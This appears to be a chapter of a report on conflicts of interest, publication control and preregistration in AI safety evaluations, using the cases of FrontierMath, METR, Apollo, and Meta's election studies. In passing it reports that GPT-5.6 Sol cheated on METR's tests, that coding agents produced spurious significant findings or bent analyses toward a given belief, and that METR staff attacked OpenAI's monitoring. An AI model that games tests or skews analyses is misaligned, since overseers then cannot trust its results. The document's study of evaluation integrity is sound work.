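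In January 2025, Epoch AI published the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems kept back for independent checks. OpenAI would get the questions in this set but not the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

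Of the lines above, the December acknowledgement covered only the funder's name. "Support" could have meant a little free computing, and one reader of the LessWrong post questioned whether it meant funding at all. Omitting the line on access was more serious, because OpenAI had most of the answers to a test on which it was announcing a record. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied under the post that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. But other commenters pointed out that a developer can honor that promise and still run the test repeatedly, keeping whatever changes to the model raise the score.

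None of this shows that o3's score was wrong. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test, for which it was still preparing the holdout set.

Fortune (2025) reported Besiroglu's apology and his explanation that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch AI had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose before the November announcement, but received it only before the o3 announcement. However, the contract did let Epoch AI tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Epoch AI told only some of them. The contract therefore doesn't explain why so many contributors didn't know. Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish both proactively. To keep such a promise, an evaluator has to secure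 the right to disclose before it signs a contract.

### What METR refuses and what it discloses

METR tries to avoid the most obvious conflicts and disclose the others. On its page, METR rules out donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of leading AI companies. Without "at the direction of," an employee could ask a foundation to send the money instead. METR's founder, Barnes, describes having to compete with these companies for staff as one pressure that comes with refusing their money.

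METR uses its free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the companies that provide them support much of its work, including work unrelated to testing those companies. METR doesn't state the tokens' value, which a reader would need to judge how hard it would be for METR to do without them. It does disclose a small contract with a government client, the European AI Office.

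METR's most useful rule is that it will disclose "any unmitigated conflicts", meaning those it can't remove, in its reports on companies. A general funding page can't replace these disclosures, because it won't show whether someone who worked on a particular report used to work for the company concerned. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed four developers, has a one-sentence statement about redactions near the top, and an interest statement could go beside it.

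The evaluator Apollo Research generally asks its clients to pay the market rate, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses any fee that depends on the result, as well as grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

Both policies are defensible. METR doesn't charge fees but relies on donations, including tokens from the companies it tests. Apollo is openly paid for its work, which gives it an incentive to keep its clients happy. Readers of an Apollo report would want to know the fee, while readers of a METR report would want to know the value of the tokens and the names of the main donors. Readers of either would also want to know whether the evaluator needs the developer's permission to test its next model.

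### How often authors leave ties out

Bak-Coleman and colleagues tested how well voluntary disclosure works in social media research. They took 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for the authors' ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. About 20% of the papers showed a tie somewhere in the text, but the search found ties for 49%. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one.

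The 42% did not necessarily hide money, because the researchers counted past collaboration with a company's employees as a tie, and it was the most common kind. An author who once wrote a paper with someone at Google may honestly not think of it as an interest. The search also missed many ties. When the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company funded an editor. The search could not detect shares or most consulting. The true rate of undisclosed financial ties could therefore be lower or higher than 42%.

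In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe several papers whose authors named a company as a funder and then declared no competing interests. They attribute this to lax norms, not concealment, and guess that researchers often consider the money irrelevant to their choices. Funding and interests also usually go in separate sections, so an author may feel that mentioning the grant once is enough. Combining the two sections, as in the sample above, makes the contradiction hard to miss.

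Bak-Coleman and colleagues also note that Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people as funded, while only 472 papers by independent academics acknowledge Meta's money. This comparison is weaker evidence, because one researcher may write several papers from a grant and another none.

Some conferences don't require an interest statement. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the leading conferences on language processing, does not require one in its code of ethics, although the same researchers must provide one when they publish in journals. Bosten and Kleinberg propose a simple statement or checkbox at submission. A checkbox alone would not have helped much with FrontierMath, where the details of the sponsorship mattered more than the existence of a sponsor.

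### The philosophers' letter

Philosophers often write about the ethics of AI, and AI companies have begun to hire and fund them. According to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026), Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender used an open letter, which *Science* covered in July 2026, to ask philosophy journals to require interest statements. O'Connor also co-wrote both studies of technology research above.

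Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* reproduces the proposal, which covers jobs, paid and unpaid consulting, grants, investments, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies. The letter had about 170 signatures when O'Connor and Callender explained their reasons in a philosophy blog post, *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*.

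Funding disclosure is useful in philosophy too, even though anyone can check the arguments on the page. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Kumar (2026) accepts this part of the letter's case, though he thinks the letter goes too far in places. He points out that a funded author can choose convenient questions, give weak objections plenty of room and deal with strong ones in a few sentences. It is also harder for readers to check arguments that the author left out.

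He mainly objects that the clause on personal relationships is too broad and that it is unfair to demand disclosures for old papers whose authors faced no such rule. He is right that "close personal relationships" would be hard to apply in AI safety, a small field in which many researchers have friends at the developers. But some of these relationships clearly matter to readers, such as the marriage between a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and Anthropic's president. Limiting the clause to partners, close family and members of the household would cover most of the relationships that matter, and authors could describe the person's job without giving a name.

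Kumar also argues that the letter focuses on the wrong source of funding. He writes that most academic work on AI ethics is critical of AI, and that criticism helps academics advance their careers and win foundation grants. Callender replied that a biased minority can still do great damage, as a handful of scientists did on climate change. Both points are reasons for a disclosure form to cover every funder. Kumar discloses a grant from the John Templeton Foundation at the end of his essay.

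In the comments on the blog, the philosopher Patrick Lin supported the letter but doubted that he could work out who had sponsored all his conference trips in the past 20 years. O'Connor answered that gifts of travel fall under normal disclosure rules, and Callender recalled the holidays that drug companies once bought for doctors. A three-year limit and a minimum amount would address most of Lin's concern. Another commenter, J.P. Loo, suggested a public register of interests that each author would keep up to date and link to from every paper. That would save work, but a paper should still list the interests relevant to it, since a web page can change or disappear.

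Lin also noted that *Science* already asks about political, religious and ideological beliefs that might interfere with a paper, and wondered where such questions would stop. O'Connor answered that companies differ from churches and parties because they often fund research to protect a dangerous product, but this did not convince Lin. A workable limit is to ask what authors have done for a cause, such as holding office or giving paid testimony, rather than what they believe.

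### Whether disclosure works

A statement can help only if it improves what authors write or what readers conclude, and there is experimental evidence that disclosure can make these worse. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Having to disclose this made their advice more biased, and the guessers did not discount it enough.

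The researchers offer two explanations. Advisers may feel that fair warning frees them to push their own interest, which psychologists call moral licensing. Or they may expect people to discount their advice, and exaggerate to compensate. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both mechanisms in further experiments. In 2019 Sunita Sah ran a direct replication of the work of Cain and colleagues. A database of replications records it as a success, although she found little or no effect on the people receiving the advice.

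Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found an important exception. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled in, while the people they advised saw only nine. Advisees earned money for accurate estimates, but advisers earned most if the estimate was at least 100 too high. The advisers could not avoid this conflict of interest in one experiment, but in another they could choose to be paid for accuracy instead.

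| | Average advice, dots above the true number | Advisees within 10 dots of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict unavoidable, not disclosed | 29 | 27.5% |
| Conflict unavoidable, disclosed | 92 | 13% |
| Conflict avoidable, not disclosed | 62 | 14% |
| Conflict avoidable, disclosed | 8 | 35% |

When advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure roughly tripled the bias in their advice. Advisees said they trusted the advice less, yet their estimates still averaged 100 dots too high, compared with 14 without disclosure. But disclosure worked when advisers had a choice, because most preferred to have nothing to disclose. Only 33% of those who would have to disclose the conflict accepted it, compared with 63% of those who would not.

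A further experiment with 248 advisers made disclosure voluntary for some of them. Only 23% of this group accepted the conflict, close to the 16% under compulsory disclosure and well below the 39% with no disclosure. Advisees in the voluntary group learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose. This is a good reason to print every line of a statement, with "none" where it applies, so that readers notice if one is missing.

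Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, cite three other experiments in which disclosure improved the advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the point applies well to research, where most bias is probably unintentional.

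Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reviews studies of American laws that made drug companies' payments to doctors public. A Massachusetts law was followed by fewer prescriptions for several kinds of branded and generic drugs. The federal law hardly changed the average payment but led companies to pay more to fewer doctors.

These findings may apply less to scientific papers. An author usually shows data and has critics and a reputation, while the advisers in these experiments dealt with strangers who had almost no other information. But reputation may not be enough. Deck and Tracy studied advisers with reputations to protect and still warn that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse. They suggest that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients, but an evaluator with sole access to an unreleased model has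 few competitors.

Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, adds that people have trouble using disclosures. They must estimate how far the interest has distorted the advice and then correct for it, and they are bad at both. They may even take the disclosure as a recommendation, as when a patient assumes that a doctor with company funding must be an expert. "The developer gave us early access" could easily impress a reader in the same way.

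The evidence therefore supports disclosure more strongly as a deterrent to authors than as a warning to readers. Authors will get the most from the statement if they draft it before accepting money or access, while they can still refuse or change an arrangement that looks embarrassing in the draft.

### When to step aside or sell

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies at least partly on disclosure. *The Shadows of Sunlight*, an article on medical ethics, argues that this gets the priorities wrong and that health professionals should first end their commercial relationships wherever remotely feasible. AI safety researchers can't follow that advice completely, because only the developer can let them test an unreleased model, but they can avoid holding its shares and can usually decline its consulting fees.

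Disclosure is enough when readers can check the work, for example because they have the data or a group with different interests has run the same test. Recusal, which means taking no part in a decision, is necessary when somebody with a substantial stake would make judgments that outsiders can't check. A researcher who owns shares in a developer, or is negotiating for a job there or at a direct competitor, should not decide whether that developer's model passed a secret test. Apollo Research recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. Recusal should cover the choice of tests, the scoring and the conclusions, because someone who sits out only the final vote can still influence the result.

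Selling the shares makes more sense than recusal when the owner would have to step aside constantly. The director of an evaluation group can't step aside from everything the group does, and an organisation can't recuse itself from its own report. Epoch AI, for instance, could remove the interest created by its AI and semiconductor stocks only by selling them. Declaring a small holding through a broad index fund should be enough. An owner who can't quickly sell shares in a private company should step aside until the sale goes through.

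Neither remedy works well for safety researchers inside a developer, who often hold its shares as part of their pay. If they all stepped aside, hardly anyone who understood the model would be left to test it. The developer can instead ask someone with no stake to review the evidence and publish their own conclusion, and its staff can state in the system card that they own equity. An evaluator should refuse any fee that depends on the result, as Apollo does, because disclosing the fee would not make the finding trustworthy.

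## Agreeing who controls the analysis and publication

Readers see an interest statement only if the paper is published. In the invented example above, suppose that Corvane's contract with the Tarnwick Institute had let Corvane block publication. The researchers could have disclosed all their grants, shares and spouses' interests, but if the model had done badly, Corvane could have stopped the paper from coming out. Corvane could also have withheld its approval until they softened the conclusion. Readers would then have seen an accurate list of interests in a paper that Corvane had influenced.

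Researchers have the most bargaining power before the work starts. Once there are results, the company knows how much it would gain from a veto, and the researchers could lose months of work.

### The medical rules on sponsor vetoes

In their 2001 statement *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*, the ICMJE editors opposed contracts that deny researchers an independent look at the data or require the sponsor's consent before they submit a paper. They accepted that a sponsor might first read the manuscript for a fixed period, such as 30 to 60 days, so that it could file for patents. The ICMJE now recommends that authors avoid any agreement that interferes with their access to all the data, their analysis, or their freedom to publish when and where they choose. This applies to agreements with nonprofit sponsors as well as companies, and a journal may ask to see the contract.

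AI evaluators can copy most of this, but the delay allowed for patents doesn't transfer well. Once a drug company has filed its patent, it has no reason to delay the paper further. An AI developer mostly wants to protect trade secrets, such as how it trained a model, and these still need protecting after 60 days. Its contract with an evaluator therefore has to cover permanent cuts to the paper as well as delays. Sixty days is also a long wait when models change so quickly.

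The developers' own guidance says little about publication. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, lists what makes an outside assessment effective, including rigorous methods, expertise, suitable access and good security. The list does not include a right to publish, and the Forum leaves protocols for sharing findings to future work.

### Terms to settle before the work starts

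Evaluators need access to all the data that bear on their question, because a company that picks the data can influence the answer without changing the analysis. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI first planned a two-day visit for two METR staff and a Redwood researcher to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. After the investigators questioned how OpenAI had assembled its datasets and reported that the material was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader set of transcripts. This worked because OpenAI was willing to cooperate, so a contract should give evaluators the right to ask for more data.

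The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. The Frontier Model Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary". Developers have a reasonable worry about security. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents at METR in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But if the developer alone decides what is necessary, the evaluator may never learn what information was withheld.

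The final say over analysis should cover choosing the methods, interpreting the results and wording the conclusions. Companies should still be able to point out factual errors, preferably in writing. OpenAI's comments on the Hugging Face report went further. In response, METR made corrections and also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Those edits may have improved the report, and METR stands by its substantive claims. But emphasis affects what readers take from a finding, so the evaluator must be free to refuse such suggestions.

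Control over the analysis also matters less if the company sets the question. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, and excluded its own inquiry and its plans for preventing another incident. METR stated these limits near the start, which at least keeps readers from mistaking silence on those subjects for approval.

A right to publish needs a deadline for the company's review, after which the evaluator may publish without an answer. It also needs a closed list of grounds for cuts, which can include trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker, but not embarrassment. The evaluator should see the text before and after the cuts. Anthropic shared both versions of its drafts with METR for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

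For the invented study, the agreement might read:

> Corvane will give Tarnwick every transcript from the tests, and Tarnwick may request other records that bear on the question. Tarnwick decides how to analyse them and what to conclude. Corvane has 14 days to read the draft. It may point out errors and cut trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker, giving a reason for each cut. If Corvane has not replied after 14 days, Tarnwick may publish. Tarnwick may always publish these terms and say whether any cut affects its conclusions. Both parties will announce the study before testing begins. If either withdraws, Tarnwick will publish the date and the stage the work had reached.

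### How METR ran the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is a useful test of these terms because METR describes its process candidly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

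No company had the right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent the companies a draft, for notice only, a week before the planned publication date. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. This is close to what the medical editors allow, but the wait before publication was much shorter.

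The companies had more power over the evidence, because each could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. According to the redaction summary at the top of the report, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from cuts noted in the text. METR decided what counted as important, and acknowledges that this was subjective. Some cuts removed interesting details that supported its main claims, and METR did not flag these individually. The summary therefore shows readers whether METR thinks its conclusions still hold without the removed material, but they can't check how much supporting evidence the companies removed.

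METR also admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the process. It offered them a way to leave quietly, and it set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out a claim one can't defend is good practice, and METR would have had reason to do it even with no relationship to protect. Avoiding comparisons is harder to justify. A regulator or customer would want to know whether one company monitors its agents worse than the others, and a company that does badly gains most from the omission. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account shows that they are wrong. But the account does show that an evaluator can refuse a company's money, as METR does,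 and still have a strong reason to keep the company happy.

### Leaving without an announcement

Any participant could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of some non-public information. METR prepared the private reports before that approval, so a company could read the findings about itself before deciding whether to stay.

Suppose ten companies join such an exercise and five of them have serious weaknesses. Three of those five leave after reading their private reports, and one of the other five leaves because its lawyers are nervous. The public report covers the remaining six companies, two of which have serious weaknesses. Readers see a rate of one in three when the true rate is one in two, although every published finding is accurate. Turner and colleagues could measure this kind of publication bias because they had the FDA's list of trials, but there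 is no equivalent list to check when companies leave silently.

The pilot report gives no sign that any company withdrew. But when companies can withdraw, readers who notice that one is missing cannot tell whether it declined to join or left after bad results. METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy under which staff should not comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, so informal corrections are also unlikely. The option to withdraw can also affect reports on the companies that stay, because an evaluator that fears losing a company has a reason to accept the cuts that company wants.

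Letting companies withdraw without an announcement can be justified in a first attempt. Four competitors let an outsider examine their internal models, and some might have refused if withdrawals had to be made public. A compromise would let companies withdraw quietly before they see any results, but require an announcement after that. An early withdrawal could still reflect what a company already knows about its own model, but it could not be a reaction to the evaluator's findings. Announcing the participants at the start would be better still, because readers could then see which reports were missing.

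### METR's terms before and after the pilot

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 disclosed, in a note on independence, that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what it had redacted: details and wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions, but the checklist's wording would have helped readers judge how far METR had relied on OpenAI's assurances.

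METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same requirement. The pilot then dropped company approval, but this change applied only to the pilot. In June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI again required review and approval. They informally agreed that OpenAI would check for confidential material and would not judge the conclusions, and METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

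OpenAI did allow some unwelcome findings to be published. The published text reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. This counts against the suspicion that OpenAI used its approval to remove all bad news. But it doesn't show how OpenAI would have treated a finding that threatened the release, which is when an informal understanding is weakest. OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath had the same weakness because it was also only verbal.

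By autumn the access had grown. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. One of Anthropic's conditions is that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

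| METR's work | What the company could block or cut | What METR disclosed about the terms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The whole report needed OpenAI's approval | That OpenAI required review and approval |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Each company could cut its own non-public information or leave silently | Both powers, and any cuts METR thought highly relevant to its conclusions |
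| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The whole report needed OpenAI's approval | The approval, and OpenAI's legal right to block some conclusions |
| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | OpenAI set the scope and could cut any non-public information | The scope, the terms and whether important cuts remained undescribed |
| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could cut any non-public information | That Anthropic had cut most of the key evidence |

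The last row is in one respect the best for readers, although it looks like the worst. METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended heavily on what was cut, and it used that right to publish an unfavourable answer. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The case also shows a drawback of deeper access, because a company's right to cut "any non-public information" covers little of a report based on public tests but nearly all of one based on weeks inside the company. Evaluators who accept more access should therefore also negotiate narrower grounds for cuts.

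### The 2020 election studies with Meta

Social scientists obtained stronger terms from Meta for studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In one experiment, they showed some consenting users posts in chronological order instead of the order Meta's algorithm chose. The academics preregistered their analyses and took no payment from Meta. The lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis and the text. Meta could review the papers for privacy and legal problems but had agreed not to reject them because of their findings. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. They reported that the changes altered what people saw but had little detectable effect on their political attitudes over about three months.

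As written, these terms meet most of the medical editors' requirements. Michael Wagner, the project's invited outside observer, considered the research rigorous and trustworthy, but argued in *Independence by Permission* (2023) that the arrangement should not be a model for future work with companies. Meta's staff handled the raw data. The academics relied on them to explain what data existed and how the systems worked, so they could hardly request a dataset they didn't know about. Meta had also decided whether the project would happen, and could decline the next one.

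Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election in ways that reduced untrustworthy news. If so, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual, and its results may not apply at other times. Preregistration could not prevent this, because Meta could still change its product after the researchers had committed to their plan. An AI evaluator faces the same risk when a developer updates a model or its safeguards during testing. A contract should require the developer to keep the tested version fixed, or at least to report every change.

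Wagner's criticism applies to nearly all testing of unreleased models. It is a strong argument for giving some outside body a legal right of access, but the terms of voluntary access still matter. The academics working with Meta could publish an unwelcome result without asking permission again, while METR could not have done so with every conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Company staff who talk to evaluators

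Outside evaluators also depend on employees who can explain what the data mean, and who need to know what they may share. That question became public in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out.

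The three dispute this, though they describe different reasons for their dismissals. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting and which she had asked it to remove. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The three wrote in a joint letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

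In the letter, they also denied leaking concerns about an OpenAI model to the press and said they feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specific reasons and did not connect the dismissals with METR.

These accounts do not establish that OpenAI punishes staff for talking to evaluators. Only Korbak reports METR as the stated reason, and the public has neither a written reason from OpenAI nor the messages in question. The accounts don't clear OpenAI either, since outsiders cannot check its claim of misconduct. METR's work with OpenAI did not visibly stop. METR says that on October 22 it published results from three weeks in which one of its employees and a Redwood employee attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring. That work may have taken place before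 the dismissals, so its publication is weak evidence about later access.

Whatever the reason for Korbak's dismissal, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, and an evaluator cannot easily tell when someone withholds an answer. Written permission to share information would reduce that risk. Anthropic included such permission in its agreement with METR for an investigation of security incidents involving Anthropic's models. METR may speak to Anthropic employees, and they may share confidential information with it. This access lasts for an initial eight weeks, which the two organizations can extend by agreement. Such a clause should name the staff contacts, the kinds of material they may share and the channel for sharing it, and it should protect them from discipline for anything they share within those limits. An employer could still accuse someone of exceeding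 the permission, but both sides could check the accusation against the written terms.

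## Deciding which studies to register in advance

Suppose Tarnwick and Corvane sign the agreement above. Tarnwick can now publish whatever it finds, but it could still run its test with twenty different prompts and publish only the result it likes best. If it registered its plan first, readers could compare the published test with the planned one. Registration takes effort, though, and some studies gain much more from it than others.

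### Choices in an AI experiment

Vaccaro's anchoring experiment, described earlier, shows how many defensible ways there can be to run one study. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions given before the user's question), three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. That produced 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1.

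This range probably exaggerates how much two honest papers would differ, because each version used a single question and a careful study would average over several. But averaging would not stop an author from choosing which models to include. Vaccaro gives the example of a paper that reports anchoring in three models from different families. The author may have picked those three from a larger set because their results agreed, even though including different families looks like a robustness check.

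A safety evaluation involves similar choices. The evaluator decides how long the model may work, which tools it gets, and whether a refusal counts as a pass, a missing answer or a reason to try again. Many benchmarks use a second language model, known as a judge, to score the answers.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score them under 12 prompts that shared the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers scored as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. Most of the variation came from rewording rather than from differences in the method the prompts described.

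DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model under every prompt, so large differences can persist when the wording changes, but the order of models with closer scores depended on the prompt. Under one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the tested models, looked safer than GLM-5, with 19.4% harmful answers against 26.6%. Under another, it looked slightly worse, with 16.8% against 15.0%. A company that wanted to beat a particular competitor could have chosen the prompt that favored its own model. Zhang had no human ratings to show which prompt was most accurate.

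The choice of judge also matters. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that judges averaged 96.5% accuracy in a classification task, but that switching the judge model could change leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. Vaccaro argues that ordinary benchmarks leave researchers less freedom than behavioural experiments do, because the questions and metrics are fixed. This is less reassuring if researchers can still change the scoring by switching judges.

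Until recently, a person had to write and run each alternative analysis, but AI coding agents can now do this too. In *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026), researchers gave four advanced agents simulated data containing no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported statistically significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas a single honest test would do so about 5% of the time. That request encouraged the agents to search for a significant result, but *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that giving agents a prior belief was enough to shift their analyses towards it.

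*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. The researchers told two agents to choose whichever defensible analysis best fitted a hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Part of the difference may arise because an agent that may report any compelling finding has more to choose from than one that must support a particular hypothesis.

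### What hidden repeats do to a result

Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Even five tests have a 23% chance.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, each result must meet a threshold of 0.25%, and the overall chance of a false alarm falls back to just under 5%. But readers can apply this correction only if they know how many tests there were.

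Safety claims often rest on whether a model passed or failed a test, and hidden repeats of the test weaken that evidence too. Suppose a safe model passes a test 90% of the time and an unsafe model passes it 30% of the time. A reader who starts with even odds and sees one pass should put the probability that the model is safe at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

Now suppose the developer runs the test three times, independently, and reports the best run. A safe model passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%. An unsafe model does so with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%. Given a reported pass, the probability that the model is safe is therefore only 0.999 / (0.999 + 0.657), or about 60%. A reader who doesn't know about the other runs will still estimate it at 75%.

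| What the developer reports | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| A pass on the only run | 75% |
| A pass on the best of three runs | 60% |
| A pass on the best of ten runs | 51% |
| All three runs, with three passes | 96% |
| All three runs, with two passes | 56% |
| All three runs, with one pass | 6% |

A model that "passed on the best of three" runs may have passed once or all three times, so the phrase could describe anything from strong evidence of danger to strong evidence of safety. A developer whose model passed all three times therefore makes a stronger case for safety by reporting every run. This assumes that the runs are independent. If the model gives nearly the same answers each time, repeated runs add less evidence, though changing the prompt between runs can make them more informative.

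The calculation also applies to groups that want an alarming result. With the same test, a failure on a single run raises the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 87.5%. If a campaign group runs the test three times and reports the worst run, a reported failure raises it only to 78%.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. It ranks models by popularity, not safety, but it provides a well-documented case of undisclosed repeat testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. Developers could test several variants and publish the score of the one they preferred.

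Singh and colleagues then tried it themselves. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the two scores for the identical model had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who chooses the best of many scores exploits that noise. If 27 identical models were each scored with a standard error of about 10 points, roughly what the experiment's margins imply, the highest score would be about 20 points above the average through luck alone.

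Arena's other objections are stronger. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and points out that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive after release. It also disputes the paper's simulation. The paper describes the simulated gain inconsistently, giving about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The evidence for selective publication is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the advantage. Both sides have an interest, since Arena was defending its own ranking and several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes in it. They disclosed that Cohere had submitted models.

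Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated April 2026, still allows developers to test several unreleased variants and withdraw them, but it marks their scores as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, it will not stop the test and will publish the score whatever it is. This rule partly serves the purpose of registration, because Arena commits to publishing before it knows the result. Safety evaluations rarely have an equivalent of the post-release votes, so a lucky score in a system card stays there unless somebody repeats the test.

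### The dispute over OpenAI's biology study

Multiple tests can also make a worrying result look reassuring. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4. All participants answered questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, and OpenAI compared those with and without GPT-4 on five measures, including accuracy and time taken.

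Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI made 50 comparisons, testing every measure on every task for both groups, and none was significant after a Bonferroni correction. However, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and made no correction.

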